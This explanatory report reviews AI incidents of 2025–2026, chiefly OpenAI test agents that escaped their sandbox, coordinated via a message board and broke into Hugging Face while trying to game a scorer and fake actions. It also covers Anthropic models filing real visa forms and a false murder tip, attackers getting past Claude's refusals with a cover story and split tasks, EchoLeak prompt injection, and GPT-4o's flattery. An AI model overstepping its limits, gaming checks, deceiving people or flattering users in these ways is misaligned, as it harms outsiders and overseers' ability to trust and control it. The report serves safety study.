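Two detailed accounts of the intrusion appeared in late August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices.

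OpenAI did not pay the three researchers, but it set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol made errors in this analysis, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The trouble began during training in May. An agent needed a file that it could not reach, so it left a note for other agents in a store of software packages that they all used. OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

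| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the note asking for the missing file. |
| May 13 | Other agents begin to find such notes, and the store gradually becomes a message board. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. |
| June 26 | Agents working on ExploitGym gain administrator control of the store. |
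| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advises that the test can continue. |
| July 4–5 | The agents' heavy use makes the store unavailable. OpenAI discovers the takeover and shuts the store down. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests with a rebuilt store. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
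| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the incident to its own agents, tells Hugging Face and begins shutting down ExploitGym. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the intrusion. Staff knew about the message board by June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not see its significance when they handled the takeover in early July. They fixed the faults they had found and let the tests resume. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, so an organisational failure contributed to the harm.

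OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the intrusion. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. It began to suspect its own agents only after an alert on July 19, when agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

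### The scale of the attack

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

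The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They gained administrator-level access to one group of servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. The attack spread from the first worker to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The agents also misused an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and another person's account at a company OpenAI does not name.

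Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems, according to *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

The AI Incident Database usually excludes testing errors, but that exclusion would not apply here because another company lost private data and had to repair its systems.

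### Why the agents left the test

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. Weak isolation then let that behaviour affect outsiders.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. Some of these were probably impossible by accident, because the weakness that the agent had to use could not produce the required result. ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of the target programs have this problem.

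The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) uses these figures to compare the unsolved tasks with the rest. If agents had discussed 100 tasks, those would have included 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and seven of the other 700 (1%), making an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to be discussed.

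Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI describes them as searching for the answers online. Wijk and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. The agents had soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the researchers understand, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the scorer would have accepted the flags.

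The agents rarely gave up, partly because OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. They were also more likely to use the message board when OpenAI let them reason longer. Bouke estimates from OpenAI's chart that almost none used it at the three lowest settings for reasoning effort, and about 7% did at the highest.

Training had also accidentally rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

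By messaging each other, the agents turned separate attempts at cheating into a joint project. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the other agents. OpenAI had taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they extended the habit to channels they improvised.

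Finally, the sandbox did not isolate the agents well enough. They all used the same software store, which let them communicate and gave them an indirect route to the internet. The store also had undiscovered flaws. OpenAI relied on the sandbox to contain its own models, which had been selected for a test of hacking ability and were unusually well equipped to attack it.

ExploitGym measured whether agents could exploit software, but did not score whether they stayed within the test. OpenAI has since built an evaluation that measures whether they do. In preliminary experiments, models compromised outside infrastructure less than one hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, as when they ran in the simpler setup OpenAI uses for research models. ExploitGym itself created the conditions that led to the harm, and the new evaluation comes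 close to reproducing them.

### Unintended actions by Anthropic's models

Anthropic's models also acted on real systems during testing. On October 9, Anthropic published a report on several such incidents, some involving American government websites. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model under test submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said that the model had not hacked its systems.

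*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the model sent them after practice versions of the website had failed to load. OpenAI's agents had reacted similarly to the missing file in May. In both cases, when something the agent needed was unavailable, it looked elsewhere instead of stopping.

In another incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Other models used basic software flaws to run commands or got around restrictions on public data. Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than earlier ones and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. EconoTimes'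 *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic also revised its evaluation process.

The White House responded that reporting such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company, but did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report one. In July, two members of Congress cited the intrusion when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty would apply only outside structured testing.

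The earlier incidents were more serious. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. The models reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Record contrasts this with OpenAI's agents, which broke out of their environment. Anthropic's models assumed that what they found was part of the exercise.

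That mistake does not fully excuse the models. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that they tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had gone to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software.

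Anthropic was less concerned about a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek reports that the model tried to abandon its task, but a fault in the test setup kept the session running. The model continued until it had used up its computing budget. It treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorised exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and considered that they might belong to someone else in only 1%.

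### An audit of incidents and evaluations

Bouke examined 22 incidents and 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. He included incidents in which an agent acted, or tried to act, beyond the limits its operator had approved. Each incident needed a primary source, such as a report from the developer, the tester or a regulator.

Twelve of the 22 incidents occurred in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. The only one in deployment was the deletion of a live database in July 2025, evidently the Replit case. In 20 of the incidents, an action had an effect beyond the approved limits. The other two were experiments that researchers had designed to keep any effect inside the sandbox.

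These figures do not show that agents misbehave more often in tests than in ordinary use. Developers can study their own tests closely, and many of the incidents come from their disclosures. Damage to a customer's system may never lead to an official report. For example, Bouke's list omits the PocketOS deletion. The Agent Incident Registry has 38 cases in which a generative AI agent failed without an attacker.

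In 13 of the incidents, the agent carried on when it should have stopped or asked a person for help. Stopping was possible in at least some cases. Google's Gemini broke into real systems three times during tests by the security company Irregular, and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real.

Few evaluations measure whether an agent stops safely, as Bouke's counts show:

| What the evaluation recorded | Number out of 102 |
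|---|---|
| Actions beyond the limits, or shortcuts that broke the task's rules | 87 |
| Safe stopping, as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of these, each as an outcome in its own right | 20 |
| Blocked attempts, scored separately from successful ones | 11 |

An evaluation that does not record safe stopping may give the same score to an agent that reports an impossible task and one that fails at it. That could discourage developers from improving safe stopping, which prevents harm. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of contradictory programming tasks. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set, but only 9% of the time when researchers let it flag a task for a human.

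### Separating the agent from its surroundings

A single score can also hide why an agent overstepped its limits. Bouke separates the chance that the agent tries a forbidden action from the chance that the action succeeds in that environment. The product of the two is the chance that an attempt at a task ends in a forbidden effect.

Suppose agents at two companies each need a file from a folder they have no permission to open. The first company's agent tries to open the folder in 10% of its runs, and the lock fails one time in five, so the agent gets in on 2% of runs. The second company's agent tries in only 2% of its runs, but its folder has no lock, so it also gets in on 2% of runs. A test that counts only successful entries would give both agents the same score, even though the first tries five times as often.

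The agent's willingness to stop also matters. If it has no permitted way to get the file and never gives up, a 2% chance of entering the folder on each attempt makes entry almost certain eventually. If it also has an 18% chance of giving up on each attempt, it will enter the folder in only 10% of cases (2 out of 20). This assumes that the chances stay the same, but in practice an agent may behave differently after it encounters a lock, so its tendency to overstep partly depends on its surroundings.

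Bouke could not calculate either tendency for the 22 incidents because the published reports describe what succeeded but do not give the number of forbidden attempts that the barriers blocked. None of the 102 evaluations was published with everything his full method requires.

Bouke's classifications also involved judgement. One auditor did the first coding, and a second person answered three of the questions about every incident without seeing the first answers. They agreed on whether agents had worked together in 86% of cases, and on whether the agent had stopped safely in 77%. They agreed on whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules in only 55%, mostly because one of them inferred an answer where the other chose "unknown". The count of six incidents with impossible tasks is therefore less reliable than the other counts. Bouke rechecked 50 of the 102 evaluations against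 their original sources, and the classifications of the other 52 mostly rest on one person's reading.

### Loss of control or poor isolation

Some researchers see the Hugging Face attack as evidence for the long-standing worry that people could lose control of AI systems. One of the outside investigators called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A United Nations scientific panel treated it as an early warning of loss of human control.

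Good evidence supports this interpretation. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that they recognised as forbidden, and organised it among themselves. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found faked actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although every fake they found was a small test. When OpenAI blocked one route to the internet in early July, the agents found another within days.

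The alternative explanation is that developers ran capable software in environments with ordinary security faults. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the 17,600 agent actions recovered from the attack "do not make a rogue AI", and distinguishes what the models did from what the system around them allowed. An open route to the internet contributed to 19 of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and the deception investigators saw was aimed at an automatic scorer, not at people. The attack also faded on July 12 after many of the agents' runs had ended.

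Poor isolation explains why the agents' behaviour harmed outsiders. It also helps to explain why so many known incidents happened in tests, where developers remove safeguards and set very difficult tasks. It accounts well for Anthropic's July incidents, since the models could not have reached outside systems from a properly closed test environment.

But isolation alone does not explain why OpenAI's agents kept looking for a way out, or why almost all those active on the board joined the attack. The concern about loss of control explains this behavior better, at least in the limited sense that the models knowingly exceeded their instructions and their developer did not stop them in time. Loss of control in this sense does not require the agents to have had lasting aims of their own, and neither account of the attack gives evidence that they did.

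The two explanations are compatible, because the harm required both agents that would overstep and an environment that let them, but they lead to different priorities. If isolation is the main problem, developers can largely solve it with better security. The researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that this will be enough as agents become more capable. OpenAI is working on both problems. It has removed the shared software store from the research environment where it tests agents, and is expanding its training against unauthorised access.

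## Cyberattacks that used AI and attacks through AI tools

People planned the attacks described below, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Some attackers used AI to break into other organisations' systems, and others exploited an AI tool that the victim already had. Tests of hacking ability gave fair warning of the first kind of attack. Tests are a weaker guide to the second kind, because the harm depends on the data and permissions the victim has given the tool.

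### An espionage campaign run with Claude Code

A campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 is the best evidence that cyber evaluations test for a real danger. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

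Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. It based this estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, according to a shorter summary by Anthropic. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

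Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The attackers got around this by claiming to work for a security company that was testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

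Evaluations had pointed to this danger. Anthropic's tests had shown hacking ability doubling in six months, and by April 2025 OpenAI's framework had listed cyberattacks. But a test of ability could not reproduce the attackers' cover story or the way they split up the work, which together got past Claude's refusals. To test for these tactics, an evaluator would have to spread one harmful task over many innocent-looking requests and check whether the model or the account monitoring detected the pattern.

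The harm was also far smaller than the catastrophes that the frameworks describe. Most of the details come only from Anthropic, which names no victims and can see only how people use its own models.

Claude's mistakes held the attackers back. It sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Developers test models for making up facts because this misleads ordinary users, but in this case it gave the victims some protection.

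### The rise in attacks in late 2026

For about a year, the campaign looked like an exception. On September 22, 2026, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model probe and attack a network with little human help. Security staff normally use such software to test their own defences. The attackers combined it with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

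Artex, an open-source framework released in July, received the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The tool disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but copies continued to spread. The security news site ThreatRoundup (2026) reported a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after October 8. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers.

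The FBI issued a warning about Artex in November and a broader one on December 5. The second covered campaigns that had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). That week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically and have a person approve payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

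People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The FBI gave no number of incidents, so the size of the rise is unclear. Part of the rise may come from organisations learning to recognise Artex, although three government agencies in two countries described the same development within a few weeks.

### What the cyber evaluations had measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the most relevant public tests, in which models attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

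Open models are about four to six months behind the best commercial ones, according to AISI estimates quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If that gap applied here, open models would have reached the level of April's best commercial models between August and October, when the attacks increased. This does not prove that better models caused the rise, because Artex had come out in July and some attackers were using commercial models through resellers.

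AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It published the results on December 1:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models received only a goal. They worked out their own methods and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. The unreliable results that slowed the attackers in 2025 did not stop these models from finishing.

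Zorz (2026) reports several caveats from AISI in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also turned off the models' safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to what the public versions would do for a criminal. This last caveat matters less for open models, because their users can remove the safeguards.

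These results came out after the attacks had begun, so they are more useful for forecasting future attacks than for explaining those ones. The NCSC expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

### Old weaknesses, found faster

AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC's explanation of them gives little evidence that AI has changed what attackers can do. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the AI agents used tools that a typical attacker already had. The agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

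The NCSC had earlier made a similar forecast, that by 2027 AI would increase the number of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. The agency's head, Richard Horne, repeated the point in November 2026. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), he blames weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long".

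On this view, the main failures were operational, and the people who could prevent them worked for the victims. Evaluating a model does not fix problems such as a hospital server that is missing an update. Anthropic closed attackers' accounts in 2025, but a developer could not have done this if the attackers used an open model.

AI still contributed to the harm. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, but that an attacker can now find in minutes. Many organisations got by with such weaknesses because skilled people needed a long time to find them. Cyber evaluations measure how quickly the protection this delay gave is disappearing, especially when they report time and cost as well as success.

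This information can help defenders even when it does not change a developer's decision to release a model. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC warned that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It advised organisations to install fixes on internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.

The results also raise doubt about the NCSC's reassurance. The best models broke into Zero Energy even though it followed many recommended security practices, so good practice may protect less well against the next attacks than it did against those of autumn 2026. The NCSC cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and it thinks defenders could probably detect such an attack. The frameworks that criminals use now are also easy to spot, though future ones may be harder to detect.

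### EchoLeak, an attack through an office assistant

In the other group of cases, the attacker uses the victim's own AI tool. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. An outsider could send an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. When the employee later used Copilot, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send private data to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything in the email.

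The paper describing the flaw calls it a "real-world exploit", but *The Agent Incident Registry* classifies it as a demonstration, so it does not count towards the total of realised harm.

The flaw was a case of prompt injection, which the frameworks and the EU code do not list separately. Researchers were already testing for it, for example with the InjecAgent benchmark of 2024. But InjecAgent used its own simulated tools, so it could not test how Microsoft had connected Copilot to a company's email and files.

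### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. That is about seven times the total losses from all AI-related complaints in the FBI's 2025 figures. Whether the theft also counts as an AI-related loss depends on how much the AI tool contributed.

By Binance's account, the attackers spent months getting into its systems, as Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) reports. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, identifies them as North Korean hackers and the person they deceived as a software engineer. The attack had four known elements:

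- A fake job interview gave the attackers their first opening.
- They used a developer tool that someone had tampered with, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.
- They gained control of an employee's computer, which Betz (2026) describes in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* heist as one of the two things that made the theft possible.
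- The other was an AI tool that Binance used internally, which the attackers also took over.

The first three elements do not require AI. A false job offer works by exploiting trust, as the false chief financial officer did in the Arup case. So the hijacked tool is the main reason to count the theft as an AI incident.

The tool's importance depends on whether the theft would probably have happened much the same way without it. If the attackers could have reached the same systems from the employee's computer, the tool mainly saved them time. If the tool had access that the employee lacked, the theft required it, and giving it that access was an integration failure.

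The relevant test also depends on how the attackers controlled the tool. A prompt injection test would be useful if they planted instructions in something the tool read. If they used a stolen login, their instructions would have seemed to come from an authorised engineer, and even a model that resisted every planted instruction might have followed them.

After the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). A company would take the same steps after a break-in that didn't involve AI. Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets by November 3, according to its co-chief executive, Richard Teng.

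### How closely the tests matched

The three degrees of match give different results for the two groups:

| Case | Realised harm | Named | Tested | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A handful of break-ins | Yes | Yes, as hacking ability | No |
| Attacks with Artex and similar tools, 2026 | Yes, but total unknown | Yes | Yes, as hacking ability | Nearly, by The Last Ones |
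| EchoLeak, 2025 | None documented | No | Yes, as prompt injection | No |
| Binance theft, 2026 | $6.34 billion | No | Only if the attackers planted instructions | No |

"Named" here refers only to the type of hazard, because the frameworks are concerned with much larger cyberattacks than the first two. The Last Ones comes close to reproducing the 2026 attacks because it also has weak defences, which mattered most in those attacks.

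The frameworks list large cyberattacks as a hazard because a developer's model might help the attackers. They do not cover cases like the Binance theft, another large cyberattack, where a company's own AI tool gave the attackers a way in.

### What a prompt injection test can show

Prompt injection tests help companies compare models and reject very weak ones. Some tests also examine what a model does after reading a planted instruction. AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks, checks for changes in a simulated environment, so a model that refuses in writing but performs the action anyway would still fail.

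The same test score can mean very different risks for two companies. Suppose both use a model that obeys 2 in every 1,000 planted instructions, roughly the rate in OpenAI's internal tests of Astra. At the first company, the assistant reads only documents that staff have written, so outsiders have no easy way to plant instructions. At the second, it reads customers' emails, which include 5,000 attacks a year, and about ten of those attacks succeed.

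The damage from those ten depends on the assistant's permissions, which don't affect the model's score. If the assistant can only draft replies for an employee to check, they may do little harm. If it can open payroll files and send messages by itself, one successful email could expose the whole staff's salaries.

Real attackers can also study a particular product and look for wording that works on it, so a determined attacker may succeed more often than the attacks in a fixed set of tests.

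A company can learn more by testing its own deployment. It could copy part of its mailbox, add a harmless file with a recognisable marker, and keep the assistant's usual permissions. Testers would then send emails with planted instructions and check whether the marker left the company. Microsoft could have run a similar test on Copilot before release, since it designed the connections to email and files. The test would closely reproduce EchoLeak, but a company would have to repeat it whenever it connected a new data source or gave the assistant more access.

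## ChatGPT's flattering update, the suicide lawsuits and Claude's server faults

The cases in this section involve ordinary conversations, with no intruder and no agent acting on its own. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI had no release test for flattery and added one only afterwards. In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic tested answer quality, but its tests missed the faults. Lawsuits over suicides make much more serious allegations about ChatGPT, but there is no known verdict on whether it caused any of the deaths.

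### The update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, came out in May 2024. OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy means excessive flattery or agreement.

For each update, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts and OpenAI rates them with several reward signals. These might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Training makes highly rated answers more likely, so the model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

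The April update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the button ratings probably made the problem worse. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also increased flattery in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

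Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect mental health and make people emotionally reliant on the chatbot, but its post-mortem does not identify anyone who was harmed.

### The warning from expert testers

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch:

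| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No reported problem |
| Expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

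None of these checks specifically measured flattery, although OpenAI had already named it as a hazard. The Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The user trial couldn't fill this gap because it measured users' approval, which was also one of the signals OpenAI had used to train the model, so a flattering model could do well in both training and the trial.

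Only the expert testers gave a useful warning. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for flattery, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Their impressions conflicted with the favourable results from the evaluations and the trial. OpenAI released the update, mainly because the trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. An impression that a model is slightly off is vague, and a company that delayed every launch over one would release very little. But OpenAI accepted that it had reviewed general behaviour less formally than the dangers it already tracked. For example, its tests for invented facts and deception mostly measured progress and did not directly block a launch. The release was therefore partly an organisational failure, since a better test would not have helped if managers had overruled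 it too.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update could have reached many people in those few days.

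OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

### The lawsuits over suicides

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. He began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself and told him how.

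Raine died on April 11, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so the update cannot have caused his death. His family's case concerns GPT-4o more generally. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that they accuse OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns about flattery and safety.

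In a court filing on November 25, 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that the chatbot had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use by working around the safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

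A chatbot can recommend help many times and still give harmful answers in between, so the 100 referrals do not settle the question. If a model responds well to 99% of messages from people in distress, someone who sends 1,000 such messages will still receive about ten bad answers.

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate the Raine case with eleven other California suits (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's father and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The judge found only that the cases were complex and suitable to be handled together, and made no finding about what ChatGPT had done.

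The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy published the order and the plaintiffs' motion in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describing the motion as partisan but potentially helpful. Five of the eight cases in the motion concern deaths, and those who died were aged 16 to 48. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the wider allegations, including that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

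The plaintiffs in the motion blame the design of ChatGPT, including its memory for personal details, its human-like manner, its flattery and its constant availability. They also allege that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, ties the coordinated cases to GPT-4o as a product in its *Case Update*. The cases are therefore poor evidence about the April update, which was in use for less than a week.

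By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew the update. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental health problems.

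If these allegations are accurate, the danger would have been hard to detect from individual messages. Habib's father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter for dangerous words would not flag either one.

A central legal question in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that those rules do not apply because ChatGPT is a service. The families argue that choices such as putting emotional intimacy before safety are defects in a product.

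In a similar federal case, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and then himself. In another procedural ruling, in April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case or pause it while the state cases continued, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had already sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite flattery as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to build dependency, and allege that it rushed successive releases with too little testing. If these cases reach trial, they could reveal much more than the company's own post-mortem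 did about what OpenAI tested and how managers responded.

### Tests for flattery, reliance and distress

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to make flattery tests part of the release process. The company has since published results on flattery, and its September 2026 system card includes the simulated conversations with distressed users described earlier.

OpenAI added flattery to its release tests because an update had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company already knew about the danger, but the incident made it a priority. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

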